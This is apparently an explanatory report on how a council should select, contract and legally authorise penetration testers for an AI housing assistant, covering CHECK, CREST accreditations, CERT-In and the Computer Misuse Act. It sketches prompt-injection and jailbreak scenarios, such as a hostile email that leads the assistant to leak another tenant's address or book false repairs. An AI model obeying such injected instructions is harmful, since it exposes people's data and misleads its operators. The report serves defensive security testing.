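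The NCSC could set a minimum despite disagreement about methods. It could require a team to attempt an injection through every channel that supplies text to the model, and to check what each of the model's tools would let an attacker do, while leaving the wording and techniques to the testers. Annex B already requires testers to exploit vulnerabilities without prescribing how. Providers would probably take notice, since 58% of those in DSIT's survey referred to NCSC guidance when creating or selling their services, slightly more than relied on their own internal processes.

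### What testers' titles and exams cover

The NCSC requires CHECK team members to hold the UK Cyber Security Council's Practitioner title and team leaders to hold at least its Principal title. Everyone on the team also needs SC clearance, a form of government vetting. The titles replaced a list of approved exams in version 1.1, and Cradduck gives March 2026 as the deadline for team members to obtain theirs.

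The UK Cyber Security Council's *Standard of Professional Competence and Commitment* (2023) sets out the criteria for the two higher titles, Principal and Chartered. The criteria mostly describe how to run an engagement well. A Principal should be able to scope a test for a large or complex environment, keep records that show whether a finding is repeatable, judge whether a finding is serious enough to report to the client immediately, and present the results comfortably to senior managers. A Chartered tester should be able to do the same for any engagement and explain the findings to a board.

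These criteria, which the Council may have revised since 2023, don't mention AI or any other particular kind of target, so the omission reveals little about the Council's view of AI. But a candidate can meet the published criteria without any experience of language models. The criteria would be just as useful to someone who tests only language models, because a prompt injection that works one time in ten needs better records than a missing software update.

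The scheme covers particular technologies through the exams. The UK Cyber Security Council (2025) requires title holders to have a valid technical certificate from CREST or The Cyber Scheme for as long as they hold the title, and to renew it every three years. Cradduck describes a looser rule, under which a certificate that was valid when the tester applied for the title is enough for the next three years, even if it expires in that time. He admits that the rules have some grey areas. The Council's own statement should count for more, but a buyer can check whether a particular tester's certificate is still valid by asking to see it.

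The CREST Certified Tester – Application is CREST's exam for team leaders who specialise in applications. CREST's *CCT APP FAQs* lists networks, applications, infrastructure, databases, containers (packages that hold a program and whatever it needs to run), cloud services and macOS, but not language models. The exam assesses whether candidates can find known vulnerabilities and interpret scan results, and includes a written scenario that tests whether they can assess risk and write a report. In the three-hour practical part, candidates work on a virtual machine without internet access.

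That exam setting suits conventional flaws, which behave the same way each time. CREST could presumably include a small language model in the exam environment, but attacking one often takes many attempts with different wording, and a candidate with three hours and other tasks to complete might run out of time before finding an attack that worked. A failed attempt would also be hard to mark, because a good tester can fail through bad luck.

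The Cyber Scheme's exams have a similar emphasis. Its web exam for team leaders tests knowledge of common web vulnerabilities and the components of web applications (*CSTL-APP Assessment*, 2025). Its *CSTM Assessment* (2025) describes the more general exam for team members as a test of the theory and practice of cyber security and the fundamentals of penetration testing. A pass in this exam counts towards the Practitioner title.

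These exams are still relevant to an AI application. The later stages of EchoLeak, for example, required knowledge that a good web tester is more likely to have than someone who has only written jailbreaks. A holder of either web certificate should be able to test most of the housing assistant, but the certificate doesn't show whether they can test the model.

According to *NCSC (CHECK)*, CREST's guidance page for testers, the Primary Team Leader on a CHECK test must have a qualification in the relevant discipline, and the only two disciplines are web applications and infrastructure. A firm testing the housing assistant would probably classify the job as a web application test. A leader with a web qualification could then run the test and fully meet the rule, even if they had never tested a language model before.

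Continuing education might close some of the gap. CREST reports that title holders must complete 75 hours of professional development over three years, under arrangements the Council is still working out. A tester could spend those hours on prompt injection, but CREST mentions no requirement to spend any of them on AI.

A firm with no suitable staff can't just bring in an outside expert temporarily, because the NCSC allows only the leaders and members on its register to form a CHECK test team. A researcher with years of experience breaking language models would first need SC clearance and a Practitioner title, which requires passing a general penetration testing exam. Even then, several CHECK firms couldn't share the researcher, because the standard doesn't let anyone do CHECK work for more than one member firm. These rules are reasonable for tests of sensitive government systems, but they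 also make it harder for firms to meet the same standard's requirement for the right mix of expertise.

The council could get round this by hiring the researcher separately to work alongside the CHECK team. That would fit the buyer's guide's advice to consider outside help with specialist technologies. But the researcher's work would not be a CHECK test, so the NCSC would presumably not check its quality. The council would also have to make sure that the same people saw both sets of findings, because an injection that looks harmless to the researcher may prove serious once the CHECK team has found what the assistant's account can access.

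### GOV.UK Chat's health check

The UK government has also published a voluntary code for AI systems themselves, DSIT's AI Security Code of Practice. Its 13 principles range from secure design to the secure disposal of data and models. DSIT and the NCSC took a leading role in turning the code into a standard, EN 304 223, through the European standards body ETSI. In DSIT's survey, half the AI security providers referred to the code when creating or selling services, and one suggestion for increasing demand was to prescribe it in procurement, as buyers do with Cyber Essentials. Even if buyers did so, a supplier's claim to follow the code would not show how well its application withstood an attack.

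GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot in the GOV.UK app that answers questions about government services, is a useful example of what a government team can truthfully claim about a tested application. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from October 2025, explains how it works. The software first rejects questions that contain common forms of personal data, such as phone numbers and email addresses. It then searches about 100,000 pages of official guidance for relevant passages and passes them to a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which writes an answer. Another model checks the answer's tone, language and quality before the user sees it. At the time of the record, the team was running a four-week trial with at most 2,000 users.

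The Government Digital Service, which runs the chatbot, completed an IT Health Check in September 2025. DSIT reports that it included an assessment of jailbreaking. The team carried out another assessment with the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Both assessments covered the parts of the system that detect and prevent jailbreaks, and both concluded that the system was resilient overall but that nobody can guarantee every attempt will fail.

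DSIT doesn't name the firm that did the health check or mention CHECK. Government guidance also accepts testers with equivalent qualifications, so a CHECK team may not have done the work. The public can't tell from the record whether the firm was accredited, or whether the people who attempted the jailbreaks had any previous experience with language models. AISI clearly has experience with AI, but it belongs to the same department as the Government Digital Service, so it is less independent than an outsider would be.

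The example still shows that a health check can include attacks on the AI part of an application, and that customers can request them before a scheme requires them. Two groups of testers also reached the same conclusion about the limits of their work, which is more informative than a pass mark. The team also ran its own red-teaming programme, in which staff probed the chatbot with hostile and unusual questions.

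The housing assistant would be harder to test than GOV.UK Chat, which takes no actions on a user's behalf. GOV.UK Chat's developers also tried to remove documents containing personal data before the search software could reach them. A successful jailbreak might produce embarrassing or misleading text under the government's name, but it shouldn't reveal a neighbour's new address. Indirect prompt injection is also less of a worry, because an attacker would normally have to get hostile text onto an official GOV.UK page first. The record covers only jailbreaking, which may be a reasonable priority for this chatbot. But if a council used the same test plan for an assistant that reads strangers' emails and sends replies, it would miss the most serious risk, which is indirect prompt injection.

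Conventional testing matters for GOV.UK Chat as well. The service stores users' questions and its answers for 12 months, and staff use a separate administration system to review answers and look for malicious use. If that system displayed a hostile question without sanitising it, an attacker could target the member of staff who opened it, regardless of the model's reply. An ordinary web tester would know to check for this but a jailbreak specialist might not, which is a good reason to include both kinds of testing in one health check.

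The assessment also applies to a particular version. According to the record, which identifies the exact model, the team monitors it for updates that could affect performance. If the team has since moved to a newer model, the September 2025 results are at best indirect evidence about the chatbot people use now.

### India's approved auditors

India's government scheme covers AI more explicitly than CHECK does. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency for cyber security incidents, keeps a panel of approved organisations that audit and penetration-test systems for government and other sectors. CERT-In's *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (July 2025) list AI system audits among the work the panel may do. An Indian organisation that wants an AI audit therefore doesn't have to argue that its application falls under a clause about component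 technologies, as a CHECK customer might.

The guidelines also have more legal force than the UK's voluntary code. CERT-In issued them under India's Information Technology Act, and they bind the firms on its panel and the audited organisations, public and private, that the relevant provisions cover. CERT-In expects those organisations to arrange a comprehensive audit of all their information and communication technology at least once a year. This may matter more for AI applications than the mention of AI audits, because the yearly audit would include even a chatbot that a department bought without telling the security team, provided the auditors found out about it.

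CERT-In, however, defines a cyber security audit as a systematic and independent assessment of an organisation's controls, policies and procedures. It defines penetration testing separately, and that is closer to what the council needs. An organisation that asks for an audit of its AI system should therefore make sure the contract includes attacks on the running application as well as a review of the paperwork.

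Putting AI audits on the list also doesn't prove that every firm on the panel can do them well. A place on the panel accredits the firm, as CHECK membership does. A buyer in Delhi, like the council in the UK, would need to ask which language-model applications the people on the job have attacked before.

Like NIST, CERT-In objects to assessors judging their own work, and it requires auditors to disclose and manage such conflicts of interest. This could affect AI applications more than most, because a firm that tests a chatbot may also sell the filter meant to protect it.

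## How testers are accredited by industry and chosen by buyers

Since August 2026, testing firms have been able to apply for accreditation in the security testing of AI systems from CREST, a non-profit industry body founded in 2006 that accredits cyber security companies around the world. The accreditation addresses the gap that CHECK leaves, because it covers a firm's ability to test applications built on language models. But it is new, and it is awarded to the firm, not to individual testers, so the council still has to find out who would attack its housing assistant and what systems they have attacked before.

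### What CREST examines in a penetration-testing firm

A firm seeking CREST accreditation completes one general application, which covers matters such as staff vetting, the use of contractors, information security and complaint handling, and then a separate application for each service it wants accredited. For penetration testing, CREST reviews how the firm prepares and scopes a test, carries it out, reports the results, and stores and destroys the customer's information.

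CREST's Penetration Testing Accreditation Standard contains the detailed requirements. *Introducing the new CREST Penetration Testing Accreditation Standard* (King, 2025) describes its six domains: preparation, scoping, execution, reporting, people, and tools. Among other things, a firm needs clear procedures for exploiting weaknesses, a defined system for rating their severity, and an effective mix of automated and manual techniques. All of these would be useful in a test of the housing assistant, though none is specific to AI.

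Much of the assessment is a review of documents. CREST advises applicants to submit template contracts rather than paperwork from real jobs, along with every document the application refers to. A firm will fail if it has less than £500,000 of professional indemnity insurance, which pays claims arising from faulty professional work. Cover between £500,000 and £2.5 million counts as a minor exception, and CREST allows only three in the whole application.

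CREST lets firms choose their own testing methods, but it looks for processes that keep testers within the law and the agreed scope and protect the customer's data. This freedom makes sense for AI applications, where testers haven't settled on common methods, but it means two accredited firms could test the same assistant in very different ways.

When a customer complains, CREST compares what the firm did with the procedures it submitted. CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024) requires firms to behave as their submissions describe, so a firm that told CREST it repeats every prompt-injection attempt, then tried each one only once, would have broken its commitment. The customer might never know, however, because CREST keeps applications confidential. The council should therefore write the method the firm promised it into the contract.

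Accredited firms renew their membership every year by sending in updated documents and signing the code again, and CREST may audit them on site. An applicant that fails can appeal and can resubmit once.

A firm can be accredited by CREST without employing anyone who holds a CREST qualification. According to *Our Accreditation Standards*, CREST assesses individuals on their skills, experience and any qualifications they hold. This could help a firm whose best AI tester learned the work in a research laboratory, especially since CREST's exam for leaders of application tests doesn't list language models among its subjects. But it also means a buyer can't infer from a firm's accreditation that anyone there holds a particular qualification.

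According to Meaker (2022), in *The evolution of the CREST Accreditation process*, CREST requires everyone involved in delivering an accredited service to register, sign the code of conduct and receive a CREST ID. Buyers can ask for these IDs, which make testers easier to hold to account but don't show that they are competent.

### The accreditation for testing AI systems

CREST calls the new accreditation Security Testing of AI. Tarre reports that it covers a firm's technical expertise, practitioner competence, testing methods, governance and quality controls, and tools. CREST also assesses how the firm identifies AI-specific risks and what evidence it uses to support its conclusions.

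The requirement for evidence could matter because the results of AI tests are hard to check. When a conventional tester reports that a server lacks a security update, the customer can check the version number. A report that the housing assistant "resisted prompt injection" is much harder to check, because it could be based on three weak test emails or three hundred good ones. A firm that takes the requirement seriously should be able to show the customer both its failed and its successful attempts.

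CREST treats the whole system as the target. The standard covers the model, the application, its prompts and system instructions, retrieval, data sources, memory and tools. It also covers the orchestration layer (the software that decides which model or tool acts next) and any downstream systems that the AI's output affects. For the housing assistant, a downstream system might be a repair contractor's own schedule, which fills automatically as the assistant makes bookings. A team that stopped testing at the council's calendar could miss an attack that sends the contractor to fifty false emergencies.

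This describes an AI application much better than CHECK's list of minimum web tests does. But neither Tarre nor Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports whether an accredited firm must test all these parts in every job. A customer with a small budget could presumably ask an accredited firm to test only the chatbot's replies, so the council should name every part it wants tested.

Applicants must already hold CREST's Penetration Testing Accreditation or apply for it at the same time. Companies that aren't yet CREST members can apply too. The requirement makes technical sense because an attack like EchoLeak takes knowledge of browsers and web services as well as language models. But it excludes groups that know language models very well but don't offer ordinary penetration tests, such as a university laboratory. The council might still want to hire such a group as a specialist alongside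 an accredited firm.

Both articles describe the subjects CREST assesses, but not what a firm has to do to pass. A buyer would need to read the standard to find out whether applicants must submit a report from a real AI test, how much AI experience their staff need, and whether CREST watches them attack a system. CREST emails its standards to people who fill in a short form. Its web page lists nine standards for particular services but not the one for Security Testing of AI, so a buyer may have to ask for it by name.

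The launch articles don't name any firm that had earned the accreditation. One of the two member companies they quote, Sentrium Security, said it intended to apply. Buyers can check which firms are now accredited in CREST's public directory, which they can filter by discipline, region, certification and company size, according to GovNet's *When Vibe-Coding Meets Real-World Vulnerabilities*. The scheme is so new that good firms may still be preparing their applications, so a lack of accreditation is only weak evidence against a firm.

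The council also shouldn't assume that the accreditation would satisfy a requirement for a CHECK test, since the NCSC runs that scheme separately.

### The accreditation for testers who use AI

A month earlier, on 28 July 2026, CREST opened a different accreditation that is easily confused with this one. AI-Enabled Penetration Testing is for firms that use AI as a tool in their own work. In CREST's announcement, Simpson (2026) describes two additions to its standards: rules for how a company governs its use of AI in general, and an annex to the penetration-testing standard on using AI during tests. A firm could qualify by using a language model to help test office networks, without ever having tested a chatbot.

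Buyers will probably see this accreditation first. Simpson reports that more than 50 members had already started the process when applications opened. A first group of firms, including Closed Door Security, has since earned it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. A bidder that calls itself "CREST-accredited for AI" may hold a different CREST accreditation from the one the council needs, so the council should ask for the exact title.

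The July accreditation is still relevant to the council because testers who break into the case files may use AI to analyse what they find. If they paste a tenant's medical details into an outside AI service, the test itself causes a leak. CREST surveyed 26 providers of threat-led penetration testing (simulated attacks modelled on real adversaries), focusing on financial services. Help Net Security's *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (2026) reports that 92% of them thought they needed a customer's explicit approval before sending that customer's information to an external or cloud-based AI service. The council should also ask where such a service stores the data, for how long, and whether it trains models on it.

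The providers agreed less about letting AI act by itself. Only 62% thought that autonomous testing required explicit approval. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered a related question allowed it at all, but one commercial provider did. The sample is too small to conclude much about the wider market, but it shows that a buyer can't rely on every firm to raise the subject.

### How much the accreditation is worth

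CREST says that its own accreditors, not competing firms, handle firms' applications for accreditation. Its head of governance has occasional access, but the accreditors share nothing with CREST's elected councils or with the assessors who come from member companies. Under CREST's *Conflict of Interest & Impartiality Policy* (2025), those assessors run the exams for individual testers. The policy recognises risks such as assessors examining their co-workers, competitors or friends, or coaching candidates.

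Member companies also influence accreditation by electing the councils, paying annual subscriptions and helping write the standards. For example, Tim Reed, Sentrium's technical director, worked with CREST on the penetration-testing standard and also announced Sentrium's plan to seek the AI accreditation. Some of this influence is unavoidable, because most people who know how to test AI systems work for firms that sell the service. But members have a reason to prefer requirements they can already meet.

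CREST is also too quick to describe its executives as "employed by CREST and therefore impartial". They don't compete with the applicants, which is an advantage, but CREST collects a subscription from each firm it accepts and none from those it turns away. In its rules for exams, CREST lists a certification body's source of revenue as a possible threat to impartiality. In the same policy, it tells employees and assessors not to criticise CREST publicly, so outsiders are less likely to hear about weaknesses from the people who know the exams best.

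The more serious problem is that an applicant can describe a good test without being able to carry one out. CREST addresses this in some of its other accreditations. Firms that do vulnerability assessments take a technical test of their ability and use of tools, and security operations centres (teams that watch customers' systems for attacks) undergo a virtual on-site audit. CREST's summary of its application process lists no such step for penetration testing. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, goes further. According to its overview (UKAS, 2022), its assessors interview users and managers, examine records in detail and watch the applicant at work, with surveillance in later years.

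Witnessing would suit AI testing well. CREST could build a small assistant with several planted weaknesses, give it to each applicant firm for a few days, and then assess what the firm found and how well it recorded its attempts. A good team might miss one weakness through bad luck but would be unlikely to miss most of them. CREST would have to change the weaknesses regularly, because firms would hear about them from earlier applicants.

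The same exercise could show whether accredited firms find more vulnerabilities than others, which is what a buyer would most like to know. King claims that detailed and transparent methods help testers identify vulnerabilities, but he gives no figures and was writing for Sentrium, which sells accredited tests. Even if accredited firms did better, this could be because good firms are more likely to apply for accreditation. That would weaken CREST's claim to raise standards, but it would hardly matter to the council, which only needs to be able to use accreditation to find better testers.

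CREST's best reply is that it offers more than a review of paperwork, and it points to sign-off by qualified staff, an enforceable code of conduct and a formal complaints process. These protect customers well against problems they can see, such as a late report, a careless leak or an attack on the wrong system, but much less well when testers miss something. If no tester sends the housing assistant a well-written hostile email, the council will receive a reassuring report and have no reason to complain.

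The accreditation is therefore most useful for ruling firms out. A council officer with no security background can't easily judge whether an unfamiliar company vets its staff, carries enough insurance and destroys customers' data on time. CREST has at least looked at the firm's policies on these. Buyers should also check that a bidder holds the full accreditation, because CREST runs a staged scheme for firms that haven't reached it yet. Journal of Cyber Policy's *CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation* mentions two stages, Pathway, which has a time limit of four years, and Pathway+, which has a limit of two. Buyers could easily mistake the logo from either stage for the full accreditation logo.

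### Assessing the product instead

A vendor can also have its product assessed and the result published. In November 2026, the British company FIOR announced an assessment of its AI Gateway, which sits between AI agents and an organisation's systems and blocks actions an agent has no permission to take. The testing firm NCC Group evaluated 72 security claims about the product, using an NCSC method called Principles Based Assurance. According to FIOR, as reported in Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*, the published report found no unmet claims and one area of doubt, concerning accessibility.

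This has clear advantages for a buyer over an accredited tester, because the result concerns the product they are buying and they can read the claims and decide whether they cover what matters to them. The company's founder said the whole process took less than six months.

The arrangement has its own conflict of interest, since FIOR sought the assessment and presumably paid for it. The result also applies only to version 26.2, which FIOR released four days before announcing the assessment. The report was therefore unusually current, but it will become less informative with each later version. A firm's accreditation stays useful for longer because a competent team can test whatever version the customer is running.

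A product assessment also can't cover how each customer sets the product up. Suppose the council put a gateway of this kind in front of its housing assistant. If the council's rules allowed the assistant to search every tenancy, the gateway could work perfectly and still let the assistant retrieve a neighbour's file in response to a tenant's email. Nobody sells the housing assistant as a product, so no supplier has a reason to pay for an assessment of it, and the council will have to hire testers.

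### What to ask bidders for

A good place for the council to start is the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which underlies the ETSI standard. In the introduction, the government justifies a separate code for AI on the ground that AI differs from other software, giving examples such as indirect prompt injection and data poisoning (corrupting the data that a model learns from or uses). The code's ninth principle, as listed in the slides *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, is to "conduct appropriate testing and evaluation". If AI has risks that other software doesn't, people who know only other software can hardly test it appropriately. Testers also need to be independent, for the reasons that apply to any security test.

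The council should first ask who the testers are, what each of them has tested, and who would replace them if they became unavailable. Experience with similar applications matters most, since someone who has spent years getting chatbots to produce offensive text may never have attacked an assistant that reads email and sends replies. The most useful question is probably "What was the worst thing you made an application like ours do, and how did you do it?" A tester with relevant experience can answer at length without naming the customer.

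The next thing to request is a report from an earlier AI test, with the customer's details removed. *Assessment and Certification*, part of an early draft standard for verifying the security of language-model applications, recommends that reports state the scope and any exclusions, include the tests the application passed as well as those it failed, and give guidance on fixing the failures. The testers should also keep detailed records, such as screenshots and scripts that reproduce each problem. If the sample report contains only a score and a list of prompts, the council's own report will probably be the same.

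The sample should also show whether the team followed an attack through to its consequences. A finding such as "The model revealed its system prompt" is little help in deciding what to fix first. A more useful finding gives the consequence and its cause, so the council knows exactly what to fix: "An outsider's email caused the assistant to send another customer's address, because the search had access to every account."

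Bidders should then explain how they test a model that responds differently each time. If an attack works on one attempt in ten, a tester who tries it once has a 90% chance of missing it. With twenty independent attempts, the chance falls to about 12%. Bidders don't need to promise twenty attempts at everything, since that would waste time on hopeless attacks. But they should be able to say how they decide when to try again and whether they clear the assistant's memory between attempts, because a firm that has never thought about this has probably not done much AI testing.

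The council may also want to ask how the bidder chooses its attacks. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* refers to several public catalogues, including OWASP's list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, a collection of known techniques for attacking AI systems. A bidder that uses one of these is less likely to miss a whole class of attack. But the catalogues don't cover tenancies or repairs, so a good bid will also include at least one attack specific to the council's assistant.

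Finally, the council should ask about conflicts of interest. CREST requires applicants to submit their policy on these, so an accredited firm should have one ready. But the council mainly needs to know whether the bidder or any of its testers worked on the assistant, has a commercial relationship with the model's supplier, or sells products that the report might recommend.

### Two bids for the housing assistant

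Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each offer the council ten days of testing at about the same price. Both hold CREST's Penetration Testing Accreditation. The table shows their answers.

| Evidence | Alder | Birch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other credentials | CHECK membership; CREST's accreditation for AI-Enabled Penetration Testing | Has applied for CREST's Security Testing of AI accreditation |
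| Named testers | An experienced web tester; "AI specialist to be confirmed" | Two people who have tested assistants that read email; nobody with much experience of servers |
| Sample AI report | A shop's chatbot: 400 prompts from a library, and a score | A document-search assistant: one planted document that leaked customer records, with a log of every attempt |
| Repeated trials | Sends each prompt once | Repeats promising attacks up to 20 times and clears the memory between attempts |
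| Conflicts of interest | Sells a filter that blocks hostile prompts | One tester helped build the council's dashboard in a previous job |
| Use of AI on customer data | None outside the firm's own machines | Drafts reports with a cloud-based AI service |
| Time on the model and its tools | Two days | Six days |

Alder has the better credentials and would win if a council scored bids by counting them, but neither of its extra credentials shows that it can test a language model. CHECK doesn't assess that skill, and the CREST accreditation concerns Alder's own use of AI. The sample report suggests that Alder's AI testing consists of running a library of prompts, and the person who might do better has not yet been named.

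Alder's filter also creates a conflict of interest. The best advice for the council is to limit each search to the sender's own tenancy, which would earn Alder nothing. Alder might give that advice anyway, but the council would have to question any report that recommended a filter first.

Birch has problems too, which the council should weigh even though the AI work looks good. A tester who helped build the dashboard would be judging their own work. The cloud service could expose tenants' data. A team without server experience might extract a file through the assistant but miss that the server holding the files was open to anyone on the council's network.

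The council can fix most of these problems before it signs. It can forbid Birch from putting case data into outside AI services and keep the tester who has a conflict of interest off the dashboard work. CREST allows members to use contractors and work with other member firms, so Birch could bring in a conventional tester for the dashboard and servers. That would either use some of the six days set aside for testing the model or cost more.

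Alder's main weakness is harder to fix, because a contract can require repeated trials but can't give testers the skill to invent good attacks. If Alder named a specialist with a record as strong as Birch's, the choice would be much closer. On the evidence in the two bids, the council should choose Birch with those changes.

If the council had to use a CHECK firm, it could instead hire Alder for the health check and pay Birch separately to attack the assistant, provided the two teams shared their findings. In either case, the contract with Birch should name its two testers and require the council's agreement before anyone replaces them, since their experience is the main reason for hiring the firm.

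## Who has to authorise the test

The main legal difference between a security test and a criminal attack is permission. If the council chooses Birch, the firm's testers may send the housing assistant the same hostile email that a criminal would. Accreditation from CREST or the NCSC does not give them permission to do this. The council can give permission for its own systems but not for its suppliers', and the assistant also holds information about tenants who don't know about the test.

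### What the law forbids

The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is meant to secure computer material "against unauthorised access or modification". Under section 1, it is an offence to make a computer perform any function in order to get access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison and an unlimited fine. According to Mondaq's *Computer Misuse And Hacking Offences*, a guide by defence solicitors, an attempt can be an offence even if it fails, and even if the attacker has no particular computer or information in mind.

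The Act predates widespread internet use, but its wording fits prompt injection well. A hostile email makes the council's software run the model, and the sender wants the model to fetch data. The sender has probably committed the offence even if the model does not follow the hidden instruction. Anyone may write to the assistant, but permission to report a broken boiler does not cover reading a neighbour's file. According to the solicitors' guide, the UK's highest court took a similar view, that someone entitled to use a police database could still be guilty if they looked up a type of information they had no permission to see.

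Good intentions are not a defence. Raywood (2019), in *Computer Misuse Act Conundrums*, recalls the case of Daniel Cuthbert, a security practitioner convicted under the Act in the mid-2000s after checking whether a charity's donation website was genuine.

Testers have some protection because the offence requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. If the council signs a letter permitting an attack on the mail service it uses, which belongs to a supplier, Birch's staff could say that they believed the letter. But professional testers know that councils rent most of their software, so a court might accept that defence less readily from them than from an amateur. The supplier could also have a civil claim, whatever a criminal court decided.

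The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding the access one has, to obtain information. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because his job entitled him to use that database and his motive made no difference. This rule is narrower than the one in the British guide. It would not protect a tester who used a junior officer's account to open files that were off limits to that officer, because the court said that this does exceed authorised access.

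### Plans to protect good-faith testers

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy does not change the law, so a company can still sue a researcher.

The UK has not gone even that far. Katharina Sommer of the testing firm NCC Group told Raywood that a researcher without "permission from the person who owns the thing" is breaking the law. Her company's lawyers thought the risk of prosecution was small, but a publicly listed company can't plan to break the law assuming nobody will prosecute.

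Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025) reported that on 3 December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government would create a statutory defence (one written into law) for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they follow certain safeguards. Members of Parliament and peers have also tried to introduce such a defence through other bills. CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*, a timeline from the industry group that wants the reform, records amendments to three bills, all of which their sponsors withdrew in 2025 or early 2026. One of the last, which the opposition put forward in February 2026, would only have required the government to review the need for a defence, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026).

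Computer Weekly reported that ministers put the reform in a National Security Bill in the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws. A later Cabinet Office press release, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, still refers to ransomware measures that ministers will take forward in the same bill. The defence therefore seems to be only a plan, and a tester can't rely on it yet.

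The proposed defence may also be of little use. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, citing unnamed people briefed by officials, reports that the defence would cover only scanning internet-facing systems. A researcher who found a vulnerability would have to stop without confirming that it was real or checking how serious it was. The defence would protect only British nationals with a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, the body whose titles CHECK testers need. Officials reportedly estimate that around 300 people qualify, or about 0.4% of the workforce.

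They would also have to do the work personally, so a senior tester could not direct a junior one. The proposals reportedly didn't address whether an AI agent's work would count. Sabeen Malik of Rapid7, a security vendor, told Computer Weekly that defenders need "agentic red-teaming" and that the 1990 Act was never designed for it. Rapid7 has an interest in selling such tools, but the Act does predate them. The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining its proposal, so the final version could be broader.

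Portugal has already gone further. Under a 2025 law, researchers who act in good faith can escape punishment even without explicit permission, according to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026). They may act only to find vulnerabilities, must report them immediately, and must not install malware or flood a system with traffic. They must also delete any data they obtained no later than ten days after the problem is resolved. A British researcher who noticed that the housing assistant leaked addresses would be much safer under these rules than under the reported British plan.

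None of this matters much for a firm the council has hired. The British defence would cover people who lack permission, and its reported conditions would rule out the main part of a penetration test, which is exploiting a weakness to see what an attacker could reach. Birch needs the agreement of everyone whose systems it will touch.

### Whose agreement the council needs

| Who has to agree | What permission looks like | What could happen without it |
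| --- | --- | --- |
| The council | A signed letter naming the systems, testers and dates, from an officer with authority over those systems | The testers commit an offence |
| The cloud host | Published rules that allow the planned attacks, or written approval for anything beyond them | The host blocks the testers or suspends the council's account |
| The model's supplier | Terms that allow the planned prompts, or written consent that identifies the account | The supplier suspends the account, and the assistant stops working |
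| Outside companies that run the mail service, repairs calendar or contractor's schedule | Written consent from each company, or a simulated copy of its system | The testers break into a company that never agreed, or send its staff to false emergencies |
| Those responsible for tenants' data | Approval from the officer in charge of the case files, and contract terms on handling personal data | The test itself becomes a data breach |

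The council's own permission is easy to get wrong because several departments share the assistant. The head of housing may have paid for it and may want the test, but might have no authority over the dashboard's network. The letter should come from someone senior enough to authorise testing of both the assistant and the network. It should also state that the council has obtained the other permissions in the table, but Birch should still ask to see them.

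Cloud hosts are usually the easiest of the outside companies to satisfy, because they have dealt with penetration testers for years. In 2025 Amazon Web Services published a list of services on which customers could test their own resources without asking first. In 2017 Microsoft stopped requiring advance approval for tests of customers' Azure resources, although testers still have to follow its rules of engagement. Both companies prohibited denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a system with traffic, and neither let a customer authorise attacks on other customers. A single hostile email is unlikely to trouble the host, because it puts no more strain on a server than an ordinary one. Thousands of automated attempts in an hour might, so the council should check the current rules before allowing them.

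Model suppliers have more reason to object, because a tester's prompts look like the misuse that suppliers are trying to stop. Anthropic's usage policy, which took effect in September 2025, required anyone to get its authorisation before deliberately bypassing its guardrails to produce harmful output, and gave jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. OpenAI's terms at the time prohibited users from bypassing its safety measures. Both companies could suspend the accounts of customers who broke their rules.

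These rules may not cover everything Birch would do. If an email persuades the assistant to reveal an invented tenant's address, the failure is mainly in the council's own limit on searches, and the output would be harmless in another context. But if Birch tried to make the assistant explain how to build a weapon, it would be attacking the supplier's guardrails directly. The council should describe both kinds of test to the supplier and get a written answer. If the council rents the model through its cloud host, it may have to comply with two sets of terms.

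The supplier may suspend the account even if it has consented to the test in writing, because its automated monitoring may react to the prompts before an employee checks the agreement. Birch should therefore use a separate account if the supplier allows it, so that a suspension doesn't also stop the service tenants rely on. Suppliers often change their terms, so the council needs the version in force on the first day of testing, which may differ from the one it read when it chose the model.

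Permission to test the contractor's schedule is harder to get because the contractor may have no security staff and no policy on testing. Birch could also reach the contractor's system accidentally, through the assistant's bookings. The contractor could agree to a few clearly marked false bookings at a quiet time. If it refuses, the council should disconnect the schedule during the test and give the assistant a mock schedule that accepts bookings but does nothing with them. Birch would then learn whether a hostile email can create false bookings, but not how the contractor's software would handle them.

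Tenants can't authorise an attack on the council's computers, but the council has legal duties over their information. Under UK data protection law, the council remains responsible for the case files when another firm handles them on its behalf, and it needs a contract that binds the firm to its instructions. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, knowingly or recklessly obtaining personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it can also be an offence.

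The safest method is to test a copy of the assistant that contains only invented tenants. But the test may miss the worst fault if the council's staff gave the copy narrower access than the real assistant has. The council could instead add a few invented tenancies to the live system and tell Birch to attack only those. If the search does cover every tenancy, a successful attack may still return a real person's file, so the contract should require the testers to stop, tell the council and delete what they received once the council no longer needs it as evidence.

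### Promises to outside researchers

Some organisations publish a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow stated rules when looking for vulnerabilities. It is usually part of a policy on how to report vulnerabilities. The council might, for instance, promise not to sue anyone who tests the assistant using their own tenancy, avoids other people's files and reports what they find.

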